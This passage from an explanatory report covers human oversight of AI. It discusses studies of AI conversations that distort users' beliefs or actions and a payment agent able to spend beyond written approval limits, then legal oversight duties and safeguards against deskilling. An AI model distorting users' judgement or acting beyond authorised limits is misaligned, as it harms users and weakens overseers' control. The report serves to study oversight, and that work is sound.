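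They rated each pattern as absent, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, asking whether to send a message now would be mild, while handing over many decisions in different parts of life would be severe. They also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user who regretted sending a message and wrote that "it wasn't me".

| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
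|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe value judgement or action distortion potential | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Signs of actual value judgement distortion | None detected |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Small percentages can still involve many people. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

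Signs of actual harm are probably undercounted, because a user who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to say so. But the classifiers could also have overcounted. Their ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can make a moderate case severe. Severe cases are so rare that if the classifiers wrongly labelled just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

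To look for a trend, they classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't fully explain this, since the rates also rose within those subjects. The rise roughly coincided with new Claude releases, but it was gradual, and the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have submitted fewer complaints about those mistakes, making other kinds of conversation a larger share of the total.

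Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Ratings were lower where people appeared to have acted against their values, probably because many of those conversations included regret. A company that relied on user satisfaction would therefore miss much of the problem until people had acted on the advice.

None of these rates measures authority shift in the workplace. The study looked at one company's consumer product, examined each conversation in isolation and screened out purely technical use. Under its definition, neither deference nor the loss of a skill, such as navigating by the stars when GPS is available, counts as disempowerment by itself. A radiologist who signs whatever a good tool proposes may have accurate beliefs and act on her wish to help patients. If so, she would not be disempowered in this sense, even if she had no effective authority.

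Anthropic (2026) reports more reassuring results from a pilot in which it let outside researchers design their own studies of its logs. A Stanford team analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of them and usually adapted Claude's output. Over half of the conversations involved work that affects others or is hard to undo. However, people can set the direction and still lose influence over the result, and the team found that they varied in how well they understood what Claude had produced.

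The pilot also exposed a weakness in this method. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could read the originals to check. The researchers first tested their questions on a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude use.

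### How to map authority in an organisation

Logs record what happens between a person and an AI system, but someone else may have set the system's defaults or may decide whether an objection is acted on. To find those people, an organisation can sample recent decisions and trace how each was made.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that highlights suspected bleeding in head scans. The table applies four questions to such a tool, with invented findings.

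| Question | Official answer | How to check | What the hospital might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the options and defaults? | The head of radiology | Ask who last changed the threshold for an alert | The supplier changed it in a software update |
| Who decides what the doctor sees first? | The doctor | Compare the order of the list with the order in which scans arrived | The tool moves scans without an alert to the bottom |
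| Who can stop the tool? | Any radiologist | Hold a drill and time it | Only the IT department can, during office hours |
| Whose disagreement has changed an outcome? | The radiologist's | Follow the last 50 objections to the final decision | Most changed the report, but none changed the tool |

The last finding reflects a distinction Gaube and colleagues make between real-time oversight of individual outputs and systemic oversight, in which someone monitors the tool's performance over many cases and can have it redesigned or retrained. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces rules and contracts. A radiologist may have full authority over an individual report but no authority to change the tool's threshold, even if it has caused the same mistake twenty times in a month.

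They also argue that people can intervene only if they understand when action is necessary and have the control to take it. The hospital should therefore record both what each person can see and what they can change. A radiologist who sees the missed bleeds may be unable to change the threshold, and the supplier, who can change it, never sees the patients. Neither can correct the problem alone, even if the organisation chart gives both a role in oversight.

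Tracing objections is particularly useful because it shows whether the organisation acts on them. Suppose reviewers notice and object to 70% of the AI's errors, but the organisation upholds only 60% of those objections. It then corrects only 42% of the errors. Telling reviewers to be more alert would do little about the objections it rejects. If nobody has objected for a year, the AI may have been right or people may have given up objecting. Seeding a deliberate error can help tell which, if the test follows the reviewer's objection until someone acts on it.

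In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) proposes a more formal version for companies that use AI agents. It combines decision logs, an analysis of whom people consult, and structured interviews to score the gap between documented and practised authority. In one example, a treasurer may pay invoices but needs the department head's consent above $500. If the company lets a payment agent spend up to $5,000, the written rule still applies, but nothing stops the agent from making payments between $500 and $5,000 without that consent.

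Shariff also recommends a separate audit of who controls an agent's goals and permissions, since that person may have more influence than anyone who approves its actions. The method is untested. A single score, such as a gap of 0.3, seems less useful to me than the list of mismatches behind it, because a company can use the list to correct specific problems, such as a wrong spending limit.

### How measurement can backfire

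Many of these measures require detailed records of what employees open, how long they look and when they disagree. Managers could easily use the same records to discipline people or push them to work faster. A radiologist who knows that her manager sees her review times may hurry through a scan that needs another minute.

Individual results are often too noisy to justify such use. If ten radiologists share 40 seeded errors, each sees four. Suppose all ten have a true catch rate of 70%. Each then has about an 8% chance of catching one or none of her four, and the chance that at least one of the ten does this badly is about 58%. A manager looking for a poor performer would therefore probably find one even though all ten are equally good. Reporting only the department's total avoids this problem and still shows whether the human check works.

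Targets create a different problem because staff can game them. Suppose the manager in the earlier example wants the override rate back at 5% in year two. The staff catch 12 errors, so they need another 38 overrides to reach 50. If they pick correct recommendations to override, wrong final decisions rise from 26 to 56. Staff can meet a target for review time even more easily by leaving files open during breaks, and they can meet a target for evidence requests by ordering documents they don't need.

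Using several measures together makes them harder to game. Extra overrides made to reach a quota raise the needless override rate, and leaving a file open without reading it does not raise the catch rate.

### Decisions with no known right answer

To measure a catch rate, someone must know which recommendations were wrong. A biopsy can show this for a tumour, but it is much harder to establish for a prison sentence, a job application or a disputed benefit claim. An expert panel can supply a reference answer, but if the department uses only the cases on which the experts agree, it leaves out the difficult ones where an independent judgement may matter most.

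Deliberately adding errors to case material tests whether the reviewer looks beyond the draft. For example, a summary may omit a letter that is in the file, or a draft may cite a rule that no longer exists. Such errors can be recognised even when no one can say what the final decision should have been.

An organisation can also measure the AI's influence directly. Suppose a benefits office takes 100 closed files, removes the names and gives them to officials as a training exercise. Each official sees a recommendation to approve on a random half of the files and a recommendation to refuse on the other half. If officials approve 80% of files in the first half and 35% in the second, the recommendation shifts the approval rate by 45 percentage points. If the gap grows to 70 points a year later, with the same officials and similar files, effective authority has moved towards the AI.

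The gap measures how much the recommendations influence decisions, but not whether that influence is good. An office buys a recommendation system because it wants the recommendations to affect decisions, so a gap of zero would suggest the money was wasted. Officials may also be more or less careful in an exercise than with a real claimant.

The outcomes of decisions are often only a partial check on them. A bank learns whether the borrowers it approved repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. If the AI wrongly recommends refusal and the loan officer agrees, the error may never appear in the bank's records.

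## What do current laws require, and what do they miss?

Most legal rules on human oversight concern the design of the AI system or the qualifications of the people who oversee it. Very few require anyone to check whether those people still do the job well several years later. If a benefits office found that its officials now catch half as many of an AI's mistakes as they did two years ago, it would have a serious problem but might not have broken any law.

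### Which EU rules apply, and when

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. Its strictest duties cover two groups of "high-risk" systems: products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (Annex I), and systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit or public benefits (Annex III). The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

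An organisation can't avoid the high-risk rules just by having a person approve each output. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) reports the European Commission's view that a system stays high-risk even if people are involved in its decisions.

A narrower exemption, however, lets a provider avoid high-risk classification by declaring that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. The provider makes this declaration without a regulator reviewing it first. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that people may still over-rely on such a system.

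In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems and weakened the duty on AI literacy. The dates are now as follows.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
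| Human oversight for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

In December 2026, therefore, no deployer can yet breach the Act's main rules on human oversight. The August 2028 date would probably apply to the hypothetical radiology department's nodule detector, since the National Law Review lists medical devices among the affected products.

Some systems may remain exempt from these rules for much longer. If a private hospital's tool is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A steep fall in the radiologists' unassisted performance would not count as a design change.

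### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

Article 14 is addressed to providers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which requires a system that people can effectively oversee for as long as it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
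- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The duty covers the system well. It addresses the overseer's competence only indirectly, because a provider can supply a clear display and good instructions but can't choose the hospital's staff. The duty lasts as long as the system is in use, but the text doesn't require anyone to keep measuring how well the overseers perform.

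Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, which is a weaker aim than reducing it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically but still did worse when it contained errors. A provider might try to comply by just adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that approach because the article demands effective oversight, so they think providers should have to check whether their measures work.

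Many causes of automation bias are also outside the provider's control. A hospital that doubles its radiologists' daily caseload makes over-reliance more likely, but the only article that mentions automation bias is addressed to the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the provider's duty wherever they control the causes.

They also warn that a provider worried about a fine could overcorrect, filling the screen with so many doubts about the system's output that overseers reject correct recommendations. The provider would look careful, while the deployer and the people affected by the decisions would be harmed by the extra mistakes.

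Lawmakers had considered the loss of skill. A European Parliament opinion, quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, warned that people who trust AI too much "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". The Act's final explanatory notes do not include this explicit warning.

The most specific oversight rule in the Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each has a 60% chance of spotting a false match, both will miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for one person. The benefit is smaller if the same image misleads both. But the Act lets national or EU law waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

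Overseers may also lack the information to understand a system's limits. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers. They considered a recruitment system built on another company's language model. If that company doesn't disclose enough about its model, the recruitment system's provider can't fully explain the system to the employer, and the recruiter who oversees it knows even less.

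### Articles 26 and 4: the people who use it

Article 26 deals more directly with overseers, requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). This comes close to requiring effective authority, because an overseer without the time or power to overrule the AI lacks the necessary support or authority.

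The article doesn't define "necessary". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave deployers' duties to later guidance. Deployers are also free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, argues that an authority can check that a deployer assigned and trained someone, but can't easily tell whether that person is still able to override the system. A training certificate from 2028 is weak evidence of how well its holder catches errors in 2031.

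Two other duties in Article 26 are relevant to gradual change. Deployers must monitor the system's operation, following the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authority and suspend its use. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

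The monitoring duty concerns the AI system, so a tool that makes the same number of mistakes every year would look stable even if its overseers caught fewer of them each year. Six months of logs would not show a decline that took two years, because the deployer could already have deleted the earliest records.

Article 4 applies to all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. It once required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the amending regulation, the duty was relaxed because it did not suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller ones.

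Even the stricter version would have missed most deskilling. AI literacy means understanding AI systems and their risks, which is different from professional skill. A radiologist could know exactly how a nodule detector works and still get worse at finding nodules without it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR: was there a real human decision?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, focuses on the people affected by decisions. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent.

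Whether the rule applies then depends on the word "solely". European data protection authorities have long held that a decision can still count as solely automated if human involvement is only a token gesture. On their reading, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A benefits official who has time to read only the AI's draft would struggle to meet that test, even if she signs every letter.

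SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores, which banks use to decide on loans. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank's later decision depends heavily on it. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this can be so even when the bank employee has formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

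This test comes closer to measuring effective authority than anything in the AI Act, because it depends on how much the automated result determined the outcome. It could also capture change over time. If officials departed from a score in many cases in 2028 but almost never in 2031, the same procedure might have become an automated decision. But nearly complete agreement could also mean that the score has become more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier also consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

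Baum and Laux point out that the GDPR and the EU AI Act call for different kinds of human involvement. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person whose contribution is necessary for the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who can monitor and correct the system. A compulsory signature might help meet the first requirement without helping to meet the second.

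### The UK, Canada and California

The UK used to have almost the same rule as Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given organisations more freedom to automate significant decisions, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

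The UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the new Act, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Deployers therefore have a reason to collect evidence of what their reviewers do, as well as who they are. Having a decision classed as solely automated has milder consequences than it used to, because a British organisation can often automate the decision lawfully if it provides the safeguards.

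Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places each system on one of four levels according to its likely effects. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. At the highest, staff must also receive recurring training. The training requirement explicitly recognizes that competence needs upkeep, but completing it doesn't show that someone can still catch the AI's errors.

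The public can learn little about how agencies apply these rules. In November 2025, Canada published a register of 409 federal AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry and found that the entries rarely described staff training or how people should use their own judgement. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search tool uses 28 banks of personal data to rank possible matches and flag travellers. Its entry includes almost no information about how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether an officer would treat a flag as a hint or as an order to search someone.

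Das and colleagues also cite a separate survey in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a publicly available assessment. Neither finding proves that agencies neglected training or oversight. They may have trained staff without mentioning it, and the directive doesn't cover every tool. About 86% of the systems in the register are for government employees, and many only summarise, translate or search documents.

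The United States has no general federal equivalent, but California's privacy regulations contain one of the clearest definitions of human review. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs or healthcare, must notify people and often let them opt out. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside the rules, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

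The second condition concerns what the reviewer does, so a bank whose loan officers stop looking beyond the AI's recommendation could come under the regulations without changing its software or procedures. However, the regulations set no minimum catch rate, and a business has an interest in concluding that its reviewers still meet the test.

### Green's case against mandatory oversight

All of these laws assume that a human reviewer can make an AI system safer or fairer. Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policies on government algorithms and concludes that people cannot perform the oversight such policies expect of them.

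If Green is right, requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. An agency might hesitate to buy an algorithm that is often wrong, but feel safe doing so once the law requires an official to review each result. When the official misses a mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame her. The requirement will then have helped put a faulty system into use and protected those who chose it. In a later Financial Times interview, summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green gave a practical reason for doubting reviewers, noting that they work to tight schedules and have many cases to get through.

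Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give empirical evidence that any proposed human oversight works. Its case would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could adopt the system.

The main reply is that Green's evidence counts against vague and untested oversight, and that better versions may work. A reviewer with enough time, access to the original documents and regular feedback on seeded errors is better placed to catch mistakes than one who clicks through 40 drafts a day. Even imperfect review can matter, because if officials catch a third of wrongful refusals, those claimants receive money they would otherwise have lost.

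Green's proposal accommodates this reply, because it would allow human oversight that is supported by evidence. It differs from the AI Act on what should happen when there is no evidence. The agency would have to wait under Green's proposal, but under the Act it can go ahead if the system's design permits oversight and the agency has assigned suitable people. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that European lawmakers or standards bodies would impose the cost on every high-risk system.

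Green's approach also has drawbacks. No legislature could properly debate each of the 409 systems in Canada's register, so democratic review would have to be limited to those with serious consequences. Both of Green's stages also come before adoption, so an office could present excellent evidence in its first year, win approval, and then see its reviewers' catch rate fall without having to tell anyone.

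### An office whose catch rate has halved

Suppose a benefits office subject to the EU rules introduces a new AI system in January 2028. The system drafts decisions on 20,000 claims a year and gets 600 of them wrong. The office names 12 officials as overseers, trains them and gives them the authority to change any draft. In a test, they catch 70% of the errors planted in the drafts. Two years later, with the same system and equally difficult errors, they catch 35%.

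If the tests reflect everyday work, the number of wrong decisions that reach claimants has risen from 180 to 390 a year. The system has not changed, and every overseer still has a certificate.

| EU provision | Is there a breach? | Who might find out? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (literacy) | No, because the office trained its staff and need not guarantee a level | Nobody, as there is nothing to find |
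| AI Act, Article 14 (design) | Probably not, unless the design caused the decline | The authority that supervises the provider |
| AI Act, Article 26 (competent overseers) | Arguably, if "competence" includes catching errors | The same authority, if it asks for test results |
| AI Act, Article 26 (monitoring and reporting) | Yes, if the office knows that the errors put claimants' rights at risk and carries on | The provider and the authority, if the office reports it |
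| AI Act, Article 26 (logs) | No, if it keeps them for six months | An inspector, who may find the early logs gone |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Possibly, if the drafts now largely determine the decisions and no exception applies | A data protection authority or a court, after a complaint |

The duty to assign competent overseers is the best basis for a case against the office. The duty would make little sense if an organisation could satisfy it once and then ignore clear evidence that its overseers had stopped catching errors. But the office could reply that the Act sets no minimum catch rate and that its staff are as qualified as ever. If the catch rate fell because workloads grew, the authority might do better to argue that the overseers lacked "the necessary support".

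Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe the human oversight, and the public body must update it if it considers that description out of date. Because this duty depends on the body's own judgment, a body that never reviews the description may never have to update it.

The reporting duty has the same weakness. An office that tests its overseers and finds the decline may have to report the risk and suspend the system, while an office that never tests them can more easily say it had no reason for concern. None of these provisions expressly requires testing with seeded errors, which is how the decline was found, so the law could discourage careful offices from measuring it.

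A claimant would find it even harder to prove what went wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision rarely shows automation bias, because an official can make a mistake for many reasons. Recreating the oversight process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts who review working conditions, the warnings staff received and the timestamps of decisions.

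Even experts may disagree about whether a decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider considers its results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer might still reasonably accept the shortlist, because EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's threshold. Someone who later accused her of following the AI too readily would first have to show that she should have rejected the shortlist.

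Bauer expects contracts to fill some of the gap until the high-risk duties apply. A client could require a supplier of AI-assisted professional work to pay a large sum if its human backup fails. But English courts refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining professional capability as such an interest. Benefits claimants cannot use this approach at all, because they have no contract to negotiate.

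### What a rule on gradual change could require

A rule aimed at this problem would need evidence from more than one date. For systems with serious consequences, it could require deployers to:

- measure how well overseers catch errors before the system goes live, and repeat the test every year
- set in advance the level of decline that triggers an investigation
- repeat the test after a large change in workload, staffing or the AI itself
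- keep the results, and enough of the logs to interpret them, for several years
- give the authority the combined results on request.

The EU might be able to introduce some of this without amending the Act again. The Commission still has to issue guidance on Article 26, which could explain that an overseer's competence includes continued performance. By September 2027, it must also publish a template for the plans that providers use to monitor their systems after sale, and it could use the template to request data on overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Standards could then change as researchers learn which tests and safeguards work.

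The most obvious objection is the time testing takes. By the formula used earlier, distinguishing a catch rate of 70% from one of 35% takes about 28 seeded errors in each round. If officials spend an hour on each file, that is 28 hours a year, which the office in the example can spare. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350 errors, or 350 hours. An annual test could therefore detect a collapse in the catch rate in most offices, but would miss the early stages of a slow decline.

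Offices that use the same system could pool their results. If 20 offices each seeded 18 errors, they could detect a ten-point fall across the group, though they would learn much less about any single office. A small employer with two recruiters might need a lighter rule, such as an outside review of a sample of decisions.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the test produces records of named employees' mistakes. The rule could limit reports to group totals and bar employers from disciplining people based on their individual results, which are noisy. But in an office with only two overseers, a group total would hardly hide who made the mistakes.

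Green's critique also applies to the new rule, since a test can become more paperwork that makes a weak system look safe. An office could seed errors that anyone would notice, warn its staff on the morning of the test, or give them extra time that day. The provider could choose the errors instead, but it would also benefit from a good result. An authority or an independent laboratory would be a better choice if it kept the cases secret and based them on mistakes the system had actually made.

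A fixed legal minimum for the catch rate could also force an office to go back to an older system, because the rate can fall when an improved system makes only subtle errors. It would be safer to treat a decline as a reason to investigate, and to require the office to estimate both how many wrong decisions its staff catch and how many reach people.

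## Which safeguards preserve skill and authority, and what do they cost?

An office whose reviewers catch fewer errors than before has many possible remedies. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty for AI agents alone, from prompts that make a reviewer stop and think to compulsory breaks. Some of these ideas are new, and they did not test whether any of them work. Experiments tend to cover on-screen features, because researchers can compare those online in about an hour. Measures that change people's jobs, such as reserving work for juniors, would take years to evaluate.

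### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a radiologist must record her own finding before the tool shows its marks, she has to read the scan, and the tool can't shape her first impression. This requirement is a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the forced-reflection designs, people had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it.

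| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the catch rate, but people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

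Forced reflection also raised the overall score by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the higher catch rate alone should have raised the score by almost five points. The difference implies that people in the forced-reflection designs did about five points worse when the AI was right. That estimate is rough and chance may explain part of it, but it suggests that the extra vigilance also led people to make less use of good advice. A hospital might accept that trade-off if the AI's errors are especially dangerous.

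The three features did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a 30-second wait. Judging first does have the practical advantage of leaving a record of what the person thought before the AI answered. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. On the harder part of the task, choosing the best replacement, the benefit was clear only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The experiment measured reliance on AI over about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether forced reflection preserves skill.

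Later tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Another had to consider how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompts. The first group judged the drafts more accurately than the second, but not significantly more accurately than the group without prompts.

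The paper's adjusted statistical model gives the opposite ranking, with the assumptions group least accurate. It also shows people doing better on drafts that contained errors, although the raw results show them doing worse on those drafts. Both reversals would make sense if correct answers had accidentally been coded as mistakes in the model, but that is only a guess. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is poor evidence either way.

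Asking people to plan before the AI starts can improve their assisted work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 workers write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half used on-screen tools that asked them to specify their goals and break down the task. This group's briefs were 0.29 standard deviations better than the control group's, but took an average of 27.8 minutes instead of 16.4. For someone who writes five briefs a week, that adds almost an hour. The group that used the tools also rated the AI as less helpful.

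In the second task, nobody had the controls, but the people who had used them earlier still wrote better briefs, by 0.21 standard deviations, and took no longer than the others. An employer might get much of the benefit by using such controls only during training. But everyone had AI for both briefs, so the experiment didn't test whether planning preserves the ability to write without AI.

Delaying an AI's recommendation can fail as a safeguard when work is urgent. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a 2025 study of AI support for time-critical medical events, some displays showed the recommendation only after an initial period of observation. Participants answered and moved on before it appeared in 103 of the 306 decisions for which the AI was right and 31 of the 102 for which it was wrong, so they missed about a third of both the good and the bad advice.

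Making advice less direct can weaken its benefits as well as its harms. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested an AI that listed treatments to avoid. The AI changed decisions little overall, whether its advice was good or poor. But when it wrongly warned against good plans, the share of participants choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

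### Hints and feedback

An assistant can also leave part of the work to the person. In the Turkish school experiment described earlier, a tutor that gave hints avoided the loss seen with an open chatbot. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) applies a similar idea to physical skill. In two driving-simulator studies with 60 learners, it tested assistance designed to teach people to park or race without help. In the best case, their unassisted driving improved seven times as much as with ordinary shared control, in which the computer blends its steering with the driver's. They also had half as many collisions as people who practised alone. The studies suggest that assistance can make practice safer while still building skill.

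In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) let users choose how much AI help they got. Most of the 704 participants practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and a full solution only on request. Between exercises, some saw messages describing how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their practice. Some earned more points for using less help: 10 for a correct answer with no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Everyone then took a test without AI.

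The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct answer in the final test by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Both results were statistically significant only in one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The ordinary 95% confidence intervals were 0.22 to 1.00 and 0.98 to 2.33, so the true effects could be close to zero.

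Points made people use the assistant less but did not improve their test scores. An employer who rewards staff for low AI use could therefore reduce use without improving skill. Access to the assistant alone did no detectable harm, with scores of 62% for people with ordinary access and 65% for people without AI. Maier and colleagues think this may be because people had to ask explicitly for a full answer, which fewer than 40% of the ordinary-access group ever did. If so, giving full answers only on request could be one of the easiest safeguards to adopt.

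These designs are easier to use in training than in live work. A hospital would struggle to defend software that found a tumour but gave the radiologist only a hint. In training, learners can get round the restrictions by opening an unrestricted chatbot in another window, and Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners.

Having the AI critique a person's work is a possible compromise. A junior lawyer could draft a contract clause herself before the AI pointed out what she had missed, and the client would still benefit from the AI's check. This is a reasonable extension of the evidence on hints and judging first, but neither kind of experiment tests it directly. It could fail if she learned to submit careless drafts because she expected the AI to fix them.

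### What aviation asks pilots to do

The most obvious way to keep a skill is to practice it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a conceptual paper on medical training, calls restoring lost practice the most straightforward remedy for deskilling, at least in principle. Aviation has tried this for longer than any profession now adopting AI.

The concern goes back to a 1996 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of what the aircraft was doing. A joint group of regulators, airlines and researchers updated that work in 2013. Pilots were flying by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing. Reviews of accidents, incidents and routine operations also identified loss of manual skill as a danger.

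The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) asked airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary passenger flights, including flying the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically. It left the captain to decide when this was appropriate, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. It advised against blanket rules, such as a ban on manual flying at night. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

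The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats and expands this advice. It asks airlines to give enough practice to pilots who work long flights with extra crew and may otherwise rarely handle the controls. It also warns that pilots know the standard test exercises so well that passing them may not show their real skill. Airlines should therefore include unexpected situations, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. A hospital that reuses the same test scans every year would face the same problem.

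Pilot training at American airlines must include manual practice of stall recovery, take-offs with a simulated engine failure, and flying when the airspeed readings become unreliable. The 2022 document itself is non-binding advice.

The benefit of these measures is uncertain. The FAA bases its guidance on studies of accidents and incidents, which can show that weak manual skills are dangerous but not that encouraging practice fixes them. The simulator study described earlier found that pilots who had practised recently flew more precisely. This supports the idea that practice helps, but the study did not test the FAA's guidance. The warning against quotas also shows that the FAA does not claim to know how much practice is enough.

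Medical evidence does little to answer that question. The clinics in the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies both continued to do many examinations without AI, so their staff got unplanned practice working unassisted. Unassisted detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. Mitchell and colleagues propose a planned version, in which staff rotate between assisted and unassisted forms of the same task, and hope it will also prevent fatigue.

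Pilots can practise without automation more safely than doctors can. A captain can choose a clear day with little traffic, have a second pilot watch, and quickly turn the autopilot back on if needed. An endoscopist can't tell in advance which patient has a growth that only the AI would have pointed out.

### What does one unassisted procedure in ten cost?

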